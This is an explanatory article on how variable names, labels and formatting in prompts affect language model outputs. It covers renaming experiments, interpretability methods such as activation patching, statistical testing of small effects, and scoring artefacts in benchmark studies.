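# Whether Labels and Identifier Names in Prompts Change Language Model Behaviour

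## What a label is and what it means for one to cause a change

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it. Prompts contain many words and symbols that stand for something else, such as the name of a variable in a piece of code, the two categories in a sorting task, a field called "address" in a form, or the letter in front of an answer option. Such a word or symbol is a *label* if replacing it with another would leave the task unchanged. An *identifier* is the name of a variable, function, parameter or similar object in code or in a formal specification. Whether the choice of label changes what a model does matters in practice because people have to choose some name, and it is also a question about what models respond to when they answer correctly.

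This Python function returns the longest word in a list:

```python
def longest_word(words):
    longest = words[0]
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(longest):
            longest = word
    return longest
```

The next version has *anonymous names*, placeholders that carry almost no meaning:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = var0[0]
    for var2 in var0:
        if len(var2) > len(var1):
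            var1 = var2
    return var1
```

And this one has *misleading names*, which are meaningful but suggest something other than what the function does:

```python
def shortest_word(words):
    shortest = words[0]
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(shortest):
            shortest = word
    return shortest
```

All three functions return "banana" for the list "fig", "banana", "plum". The Python interpreter uses a name only to connect the places where it occurs, so changing the name consistently doesn't affect the loop, the comparison or the result. But the name `shortest_word` could easily lead a person skimming the code, or a language model, to answer "fig".

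A language model receives a program as *tokens*, chunks of text that a tokenizer cuts according to how often character sequences occurred in a large body of text. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) contrasts this with how a compiler splits code. Python always splits `x+1` into the same three units, whereas a model's tokenizer may turn `triangle_area` into two tokens and `TRIANGLE_AREA` into three. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each run uses only the trained weights and the text in the prompt. The words `longest` and `shortest` are part of that text, and no step removes them.

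Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in models of the standard design, different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. The model computes its next prediction from that state alone. Exceptions have probability zero under ordinary training, though engineers can create them, for instance by rounding a model's numbers to save memory. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. The three functions above therefore put a model into three different states, and the output probabilities will usually differ too, if only very slightly.

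Changing a name does make a difference, so the useful questions are how large the difference is, whether it has a consistent direction, and whether it replicates on other tasks. Li and colleagues changed the casing of identifiers in the inputs to nine older code models from the Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point under every casing rule, but individual answers were less stable. Across all the rewrites, which also included added spaces, the best of the nine models (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) switched between right and wrong in 6.09% of the cases where the rewrite altered the input. A targeted edit may also change answers only about as often as an incidental one. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's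 gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

### The effect of a name

Let $Y_i(a)$ be the measured outcome on task $i$ when the prompt contains name $a$, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $Y_i(b)$ the outcome when the prompt contains name $b$ and is otherwise identical. The *effect of a name* is the average difference over $n$ tasks:

$$\text{effect}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_i(a) - Y_i(b)\,\right]$$

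The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over repeated samples, because a model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model solves 150 of 200 tasks with the original names. After a renaming, it fails 18 of those tasks but solves 12 that it had failed before. Thirty results have changed, or 15% of the total, but the effect on accuracy is a drop of six tasks in 200, or three percentage points.

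The same formula can measure a *directional effect*, a shift of the output towards the meaning of the name, if an answer scores 1 when it matches what the name suggests ("fig" in the example) rather than when it is correct. A loss of accuracy does not establish a directional effect, since a model that had lost track of the task could just as well give an unrelated wrong answer such as "plum".

Well-named prompts probably do tend to do well, but that doesn't show that the names are the cause. A programmer who writes `longest_word` instead of `f2` probably also writes cleaner loops and describes the task better, and simple functions are easier to name. The usual remedy in causal inference is to compare a prompt with a rewritten copy that is otherwise identical. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) does this for politeness by pairing each prompt with a version in the opposite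 tone and comparing the lengths of GPT-4-Turbo's replies. Changing only the tone proved difficult. The researchers excluded pairs whose two versions differed too much in length, and when they read 100 of the excluded pairs, they found that the rewriting had mostly corrected grammatical errors as well as changing the tone.

Swapping one word is safer, but besides the meaning it can change the word's frequency, its length in tokens, and the words that usually appear near it in the training text. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment. The effect of writing `shortest_word` in place of `longest_word` is still well defined, but the effect of "a misleading name" in general is not, until somebody has tried several misleading names and found that they act alike.

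### Three ways a name can act

A name can act as evidence about the thing it names. Programmers usually call a function `longest_word` because it finds the longest word, and a model that ignored this would be throwing information away. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who tested models on renamed code, make the point against a hasty reading of their own results, and add that human programmers too lean on telling names and form false first impressions from misleading ones. Where a snippet calls a function whose body is elsewhere, the name may be the best evidence there is. The weight it deserves shrinks as other evidence comes in. Once the body is in the prompt and settles what the function returns, the name should count for nothing on that question. (On the question of whether the function contains a bug, a mismatch between name and body is about the best clue available.)

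A name can also act as an instruction. When a user asks a model to fill in the empty body of `def shortest_word(words):`, the name specifies the task, as does a field called `summary_in_french` in an output form. The user wants the model to follow such a name, and changing it changes the task. However, it can be hard to tell whether a name is acting as an instruction or as evidence. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the start of a function for mean absolute deviation, with names taken from a function that counts even and odd numbers. The model completed it by counting even and odd numbers. They interpreted this as misleading names overriding the existing code. But they had also removed the task description, which left the function's name as the closest thing to a request, and a human programmer might have followed it too.

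The remaining case is an association that has no bearing on the task. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When told that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, models tend to answer that he is a school bus driver. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether models might be treating the preference as weak evidence about the person, by giving the preference to somebody else. Its prompts state that Henry likes koalas and then ask for Michael's favourite food. Each completion was compared with one written without the koala sentence, and by chance it would be closer in meaning to koalas half the time. All nine models exceeded that rate, and four of them leaked more when the names differed than when they matched.

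In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, pooled over the same nine models, the share of "female" answers about an unnamed person rose from 14.2% to 34.8% when the person had walked past something stereotypically feminine, such as a cosmetics store, without going in. Eight of the nine models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. The prompts also used ordinary words rather than labels, so the experiment shows that this route exists but not how much labels affect answers through it.

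Leakage of this kind is an error by construction, because Henry's koalas contain no information about Michael's dinner and should have no influence on the answer. When a name is evidence, it should usually have some influence, and the model is wrong only if it gives the name too much weight. Both errors produce the same wrong answer. If a model answers "fig" for `shortest_word`, it may have relied on the name as a description of what the function does, or the word "shortest" may have made a short fruit more likely.

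### Tools for telling them apart

*Behaviour-preserving renaming*, which computer scientists call alpha-renaming, replaces a name everywhere it occurs, so that the program or problem stays the same. The new name must not collide with one already in use. If the loop variable in the first function were also called `longest`, the function would return the last word of the list. Nothing outside the snippet may depend on the old name either, which rules out renaming Python's built-in `len` or a function that another part of the program looks up by name while running. Shen and colleagues therefore rename only identifiers that the snippet defines, leave out cases where a name affects such lookups, and check that the program's syntax tree is identical before and after except for the names. Outside code, the equivalent is to replace "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", state what the letters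 stand for, and translate the answers back before scoring them.

*In-context learning* means that a model picks up a task from *demonstrations*, which are worked examples in the prompt, each with an input and its answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as performing a new task by conditioning on a few input-label pairs; the model's weights do not change. Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) call prompts zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot according to the number of demonstrations. In-context learning gives a label two sources of meaning. "Negative" has its ordinary English meaning and the meaning the demonstrations give it, and an experimenter can make the two conflict by labelling every positive review "negative".

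The *logit lens* shows which next token a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. At each token position, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the stream after any layer as the token's initial numbers plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Normally the model converts the stream into scores for the next token (logits) only after the last layer. The lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion earlier. Leaving aside a normalisation step, it computes $\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$, where $W_U$ is the conversion matrix and $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. With `shortest_word`, one could check whether "banana" overtakes "fig", and at which layer. The readings need careful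 interpretation, since *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for two older models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Even when a classifier can accurately read information from a model's internal states, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it answers. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify a variable's job in a program from the internal states of five models (Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, 2 to 12 billion parameters). One such job is keeping the best candidate so far, as `longest` does. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the classifiers' scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 88 on a scale where guessing earns 50. The classifiers could therefore still identify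 the job without the name, at least while comments and other names stayed in place.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations, the numbers at each layer and position, by changing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the sentences "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre sentence and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. They repeat this for the other layers and positions. Researchers can also patch activations from a corrupted run into a clean one, which tests whether an activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree. For example, if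 either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one of them changes nothing.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied this to 45 short Python functions in which a name or comment contradicted the code, such as "odd" where the code tests for even numbers. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (CodeLlama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1) predicted the output, and their accuracy fell by 39.7 points on average. The size of that drop means little by itself, because the researchers kept only functions that at least one of the models got wrong.

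In the patching results, the difference was easiest to transfer at the changed word around layer 2, at a few tokens elsewhere in the code around layers 10 to 11, and at the final position around layers 23 to 26, out of 28 or 32. The first and last of these are close to guaranteed, because only the changed word differs at the start and the answer is read from the final position. The middle result shows that the misleading word had by then altered how the model handled other parts of the program, in one case the `0` in the test for evenness. Copying the state of one such token typically moved the model about half of the way to the other answer (a median of 0.52, where 1 is the whole way). Accuracy scores could not have revealed this, because they would have looked the same if the word had bypassed the code and affected only the last step.

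Patching can also mislead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different choices of metric and corruption method can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that causal claims from patching depend on but that researchers often leave unstated, including that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems, and Abdelsalam and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Finally, patching can show where a name has an influence but not what kind of influence it is. The path from "shortest" to "fig" could look much the same whether the name worked as evidence or as mere association. Separating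 the two requires prompts designed for that purpose, such as those in which Chen and colleagues gave the koalas to Henry.

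## How the effect of a name is measured, and how noise passes for one

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so different answers to two prompts that differ only in a name don't by themselves show that the name matters. Some of this variation comes from a deliberate setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, but the output can still vary because servers process requests in batches and the results depend slightly on the batch. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct completions. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs, most of all in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of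 thought.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across runs and found that they varied negligibly near 0 and 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise is therefore worst on tasks where the model splits its probability between answers, which are also the tasks where a name could most easily change the answer.

Rewording a question usually changes whether a model answers correctly more often than rerunning it does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put questions from three benchmarks to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers to each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between wordings than between repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between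 repeated answers. The wording had a real effect, but a researcher who collected only one answer per wording would have attributed the whole 17.2% to it, including the part due to sampling noise. Even at temperature 0, rerunning one wording changed correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

It helps to measure first how much a model's output varies when the prompt stays the same. *Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) requested code five times for each unaltered prompt at temperature 0 and compared the structure of the resulting programs. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached a similarity of about 0.9 out of 1, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku were less stable. On the researchers' own open-ended tasks, similarity was only about 0.7.

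### Building the test

Suppose researchers want to know whether misleading function names make a model worse at predicting what code returns. They should use the same 300 functions with every kind of name, because difficulty probably varies far more between functions than between kinds of name. They also need a version with anonymous names. Replacing the original names with anonymous ones removes information, and replacing anonymous names with misleading ones adds wrong information. Without the anonymous version, researchers can't measure these two harms separately. An equally apt name, such as `longest_term` for `longest_word`, is another useful control. It shows how much an edit affects the model's accuracy when the meaning stays the same, much as the paraphrases did in the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues.

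Researchers need to test each function with several misleading names. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats tasks, prompt variants and repeated runs as separate random sources of error, and the error from each shrinks as researchers average over more of them. Averaging over names works this way only if all the names in a category are of the same kind. Testing more names does not reduce error from the choice of model, temperature or scoring method.

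A replacement name should have as many tokens as the original. A longer name moves all the text after it to a later position, which can affect the model regardless of what the name means. Tokenizers differ, so researchers have to redo this matching for each model family.

Repeated samples deal with the model's own randomness. Let $V_{\text{task}}$ be the variance of the true effect from task to task, and $V_{\text{sample}}$ the variance that sampling adds to the measured difference on a single task. With $n$ tasks and $K$ samples per task under each name, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

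$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{sample}}}{K}\right).$$

Drawing more samples per task reduces only the sampling noise, so it can't make up for having too few tasks, but it often helps a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions (a paired comparison), sampling noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison at 50% accuracy needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over samples lowers it to between 2 and 4. One model's results under two prompts should be even more alike than two models' results, so an experiment on names probably gains at least as much from pairing and averaging.

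Researchers should write down which outcome counts and how they will score it before they see any results, because the choice can decide the finding. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) attributed 36.4% of the variance in originality to the prompt. They attributed only 4.2% of the variance in the quantity of output to the prompt, and 33.7% to resampling the same prompt. A researcher who chose between these two outcomes after seeing the results could report that prompts matter greatly or hardly at all.

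### A worked example

Say the model solves 240 of the 300 tasks with the original names. After the renaming it fails 12 of those and solves 8 that it had failed before, which leaves it at 236. Accuracy has fallen by 4/300, or 1.3 points. The 280 tasks with the same result both times carry no information about which name is better, so the exact McNemar test ignores them. If the name made no difference, each of the 20 changed tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8, in either direction:

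$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{2 \times 263{,}950}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.50$$

Twenty coin tosses would give a split this uneven about half the time. Now suppose that the renaming loses 30 tasks and gains 10. Accuracy falls by 20/300, or 6.7 points, and

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{40}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{40} = \frac{2 \times 1{,}221{,}246{,}132}{1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776} \approx 0.002.$$

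The evidence for an effect is the imbalance between losses and gains, which is hard to attribute to chance. The total of 40 changes is not in itself evidence, because some results change between runs without any renaming. At the top of the range that Faghih and colleagues found for temperature 0, rerunning 300 tasks would change about 15 results.

If the researchers ignored the pairing and compared 80.0% with 73.3% as though the scores came from two separate sets of 300 tasks, the same data would give a p-value of about 0.053. The McNemar test needs a single right-or-wrong result for each task under each name. With several samples or several names, the researchers should first average within each task and then test the 300 differences, for instance with a paired t-test. Treating five names on 300 tasks as 1,500 independent results would overstate the evidence.

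A p-value of 0.05 is also weaker evidence when researchers run many tests. Across twenty independent tests of names with no effect, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Searching a long list of irrelevant phrases for the best-scoring one is an extreme case, because some phrase always scores highest. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on. If the second renaming above had the smallest p-value of twenty tests, its corrected value would be $20 \times 0.0022 = 0.044$, still just below 0.05.

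*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports an apparent prompt effect that proved to be a false alarm. Ku gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and a demand for the answer letter alone. On 77 questions, the small model DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%, respectively. An extension of the McNemar test to three conditions gave p = .010, which a Holm correction for the eight models would have raised to .08. The 17-point gap disappeared on 1,037 other questions, where the scores were 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% (p = .617).

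Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, followed most of these rules in a repeated game between two model agents. They matched 30 runs per condition by random seed, chose the cooperation rate as their primary outcome, and applied the Holm correction. They counted each ten-round run as one observation because the rounds within a run depend on each other. When they changed how earlier rounds were formatted for the agents, the largest gap between formats was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, which was significant, and 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not. Without some measure of noise, a reader would have wrongly taken the larger gap as the stronger evidence of an effect.

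### When the scoring creates the effect

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on formatting alone. They varied the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering style in 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks without changing the words. They tested LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. For each task they sampled ten formats and recorded the *spread*, the best accuracy minus the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the spread for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points on one task. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points in a search over 320 formats.

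The spread between the best and worst formats is never negative, so some of it is bound to be noise. If a fifth of 1,000 answers were coin tosses, ten equally good formats would still have a spread of about two points. The median spread of 7.5 points is well above that. Sclar and colleagues also used McNemar tests when two models swapped ranks between formats. For LLaMA-2-13B against 70B, 76% of the reversals of at least two points were significant under both formats. But they found no consistent direction in the effects. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, and when they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved the same way both times in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the formats were ordered at random.

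The scoring method affected the results. The study's main method, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities of the permitted answers as the next token and takes the highest, even if the model would have written something else. The other method required the output to begin with the exact expected answer. In one four-way classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the score from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the classes were balanced, so 4.3% looks more like a systematic preference for some wrong label than an inability to do the task.

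Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether scoring explains such results. They ran seven models (four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods where available, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the correct one in meaning. For Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, likelihood scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when the judge did the scoring.

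Two further results support their reading. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the rigid scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed closely (rank correlations of 0.959 and 0.965). The standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat also fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer models do not fully explain the improvement. However, Hua and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and mostly reworded their templates, whereas Sclar and colleagues reformatted worked examples, largely for models without instruction tuning. It remains unclear how much of the 2023 spread was an artefact, but the reply is a good reason to distrust the largest figures.

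Some instability remained. When three people checked a sample of the answers by hand, the answers from all 12 templates received the same verdict on only 73% of questions, and on only 52% of questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark. Average accuracy was stable partly because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

Scoring artefacts also persist in recent work. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a mathematics test that required the answer in a LaTeX box within 50 tokens. Models lost marks by leaving out the box or by copying the template instead of filling it in, and the rates of both errors varied with the wording across six models. Experiments on labels are especially prone to scoring errors because the scorer often searches for the label itself. If researchers replace "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", a program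 that searches the reply for a label will mistake the "A" in "A moving film" for one.

### Prompts that leave the task unclear

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) trace much of the remaining sensitivity to prompts that never state the task. A minimal prompt for judging film reviews may contain only the review and an unfinished line, with no request or list of permitted answers. For each of seven datasets, they wrote ten prompts of this sort and ten with full instructions. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each with and without instruction tuning.

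On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3% across the full prompts, though average accuracy was only about 3% higher with the full prompts. But on the AG News dataset, full prompts did worse than minimal ones for every model under likelihood scoring. Adding two demonstrations per class was the most reliable remedy.

Minimal prompts may be so unstable because they leave the permitted labels very improbable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the labels received probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$ after a minimal prompt, so likelihood scoring was choosing among words that the model would almost never have written. Across prompts for this model, the average probability of the label tokens correlated with accuracy at 0.757, which makes low label probability a useful warning sign that is easy to compute. It is less reliable for other models. The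 correlation was 0.532 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B, where label probability accounts for only about 11% of the variance in accuracy ($0.337^2$). Because these are only correlations, raising the label probability would not necessarily improve the answers.

When researchers replace a descriptive label such as "negative" with an arbitrary one such as "B", they also remove a partial explanation of what the label means. Unless both prompts define their labels, the experiment compares a clear task with an unclear one, and the drop in accuracy measures the effect of the missing instructions.

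### Which edits should matter most

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why small edits matter at all. Let $h_0$ be the model's internal state for the original prompt, $h_1$ the state for the edited one, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the model's complicated response with a straight line:

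$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0), \qquad g = \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)$$

The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the log probability in every direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the states, $\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 5 apart, the log probability changes by at most 0.5, so a token with probability 0.30 can rise to at most $0.30 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.49$.

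In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but too slowly to stop the product of the two from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Within each model family, models with a higher limit also tended to score as more sensitive on an existing measure.

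The account predicts that edits are riskier the further they move the model's internal state. Liu and Chu tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that edits that shifted tokens from their old positions moved the state more than synonym swaps did. Typing errors moved it more than stray spaces or capitals, and paraphrases moved it least. The advice to match names for token length follows from these results, as does the prediction that a cleanly tokenized new name should disturb a model less than a misspelt one.

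Results from larger models partly support this. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst edit to individual words, such as typing errors and altered spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning dropped by 9.3 and 5.7 points. Both models date from 2025, and these numbers are probably too high, since each reflects whichever edit in its group lowered the score most in a single run.

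The account is incomplete as an explanation. The limit is on how much an answer *could* change, and if the state moves at right angles to the gradient, the linear estimate of the change is zero however far the state moves. That estimate is reliable only over short distances, but the measured distances become large. Liu and Chu showed that forcing the two states to coincide at one layer reduces sensitivity, but almost any theory would predict that. The limit also has no sign, so it can't be used to predict whether `shortest_word` pushes the answer towards "fig" or "plum".

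### What each kind of result can show

If accuracy still drops under anonymous names with the controls above in place, the original names were helping, but the model may still be able to follow the code without them. Familiar tasks can hide the effect of names. When Paleyes and colleagues altered prompts, the generated code changed least for old LeetCode problems, which the models had probably seen in training.

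To establish a directional effect, researchers have to count how often the model gives the answer that a misleading name suggests, both with that name and with an anonymous one. If such answers rise from 9% with the anonymous name to 21% with the misleading one, while other errors stay at 11%, the name's meaning has influenced the output. The McNemar test can check this rise in the same way as a fall in accuracy. If the suggested answers rise only from 9% to 10% while other errors double, the name has mostly made the model less accurate without steering it toward the suggested answer.

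A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The first renaming above had a p-value of 0.50, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.6. An equivalence test sets a margin in advance, say two points, and checks whether the data rule out larger effects in both directions. If a renaming changes results on 6.7% of tasks, as that one did, the test requires at least 450 tasks for a two-point margin, even when losses and gains balance exactly.

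Ku applied such a test to the 1,037 law questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within a two-point margin in all nine comparisons between prompts. The two small distilled models showed no significant differences either, but they met the margin in none of the nine, so it remains unclear whether the prompts affect them. The result for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 is also limited, because they answered about 98 to 99% of the questions correctly under every prompt, and a change of wording has little room to affect a model that is confident in nearly every answer.

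## Identifiers in code that a model must understand

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the first line of this snippet, `len` prints things and `print` counts them:

```python
len, print = print, len

def show_count(items):
    "Print how many items there are."
```

The correct body is therefore `len(print(items))`, which almost no programmer would write. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a swap of this kind before each of 1,000 documented functions from GitHub. They compared the probability a model gave to the original body, now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected body. Every model gave the wrong body the higher probability. In two families, OPT and the first GPT-3 models, this preference grew stronger with size. The CodeGen models, which specialise in code, showed no clear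 trend. The chat models of the time did not report probabilities, so the researchers showed them both bodies and asked which was correct. Two early Claude models picked the right one in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%.

All of those models are obsolete. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) reran the test on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 1.65% and 2.80% when they answered immediately, slightly below GPT-3.5. When they reasoned in writing first, GPT-4.1-nano reached 14.35%, but GPT-4o-mini reached only 1.90%. Both models are small, so these scores are weak evidence about larger models that reason at length.

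The swap is also an unusual test of how names affect a model. The wrong body is the exact text from GitHub, so a model may favour it because that function was in its training data. And `len` has had one meaning in almost all Python code, whereas programmers invent most names as they write code.

### Four tasks, four kinds of name

Shen and colleagues' framework, Face/Off, tests the names that programmers make up by giving the same snippet four sets of them: the original names, near-synonyms picked with the small code model CodeBERT, anonymous names such as `func0` and `var0`, and misleading names from an unrelated "donor" function. The donor's function name replaces the original function name, its first parameter name replaces the original first parameter name, and so on.

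The syntax tree has to stay identical apart from the names, so nothing else in the code changes. Only 2 of 600 descriptions contained the function's name, and the researchers changed it there too so that the text would not reveal the original.

The simplest task was to classify whether a description matched a code snippet. Half of the descriptions were correct and half came from other functions chosen at random. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 88.3% with the original names, 84.7% with near-synonyms, 79.7% with anonymous names and 67.9% with misleading ones.

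In code search, a system ranks snippets by how well they fit a query. Its score is 100 divided by the rank of the right snippet, averaged over queries, so a system that always put the right snippet second would score 50. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91.5 with original names, 72.2 with anonymous names and 47.2 with misleading ones. GraphCodeBERT, a small model that also receives information about how data flows through the program, did little better (94.0, 79.8 and 45.8).

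The researchers scored summaries by how much of a human-written description the model's sentence reproduced. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 17.8 to 14.4 and 13.7. The measure is crude, since GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0 both on intact code with anonymous names and on snippets whose tokens the researchers had shuffled.

The last task was to complete a half-written function from HumanEval without its description. GPT-4o-mini passed the tests on 88.2% of the problems with original names, 83.9% with anonymous names and 73.2% with misleading ones. Some of this drop may come from models treating the function's name as a request.

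### Which way the errors go

The matching scores alone don't show that misleading names lead a model to read their meaning into the code. With original and anonymous names, GPT-4o-mini rejected every mismatched description, so it lost points only by rejecting correct ones. It accepted 76.5% of the correct descriptions with original names, 59.5% with anonymous names and 39.2% with misleading names. A model that had only become less sure of what the code did could produce the same pattern. "No" is also a defensible answer when a function called `shortest_word` is described as returning the longest word.

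Shen and colleagues therefore changed the question so that the model had to choose between two descriptions, the correct one and the one that belonged to the donor function.

| Model | Matching: original | Matching: anonymous | Matching: misleading | Choice: original | Choice: anonymous | Choice: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 67.6% | 57.2% | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
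| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

(Shen and colleagues also give GPT-3.5-turbo's matching score with anonymous names as 71.5% elsewhere, so that cell is uncertain.)

GPT-4o-mini chose the correct description 99.0% of the time when the names were anonymous, so it could tell the two functions apart from the code alone. With misleading names, its accuracy fell to 76.1%, although the code and the two descriptions were the same. The effect was directional, because the only wrong option was the description that the misleading names suggested.

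The summaries suggest that misleading names draw models towards the donor rather than only confusing them until they guess. Guessing could explain why models picked the donor in a two-way choice, since half of all guesses would land on it. But guessing would not explain why, under misleading names, the models' summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random function's, though they still resembled the correct description most.

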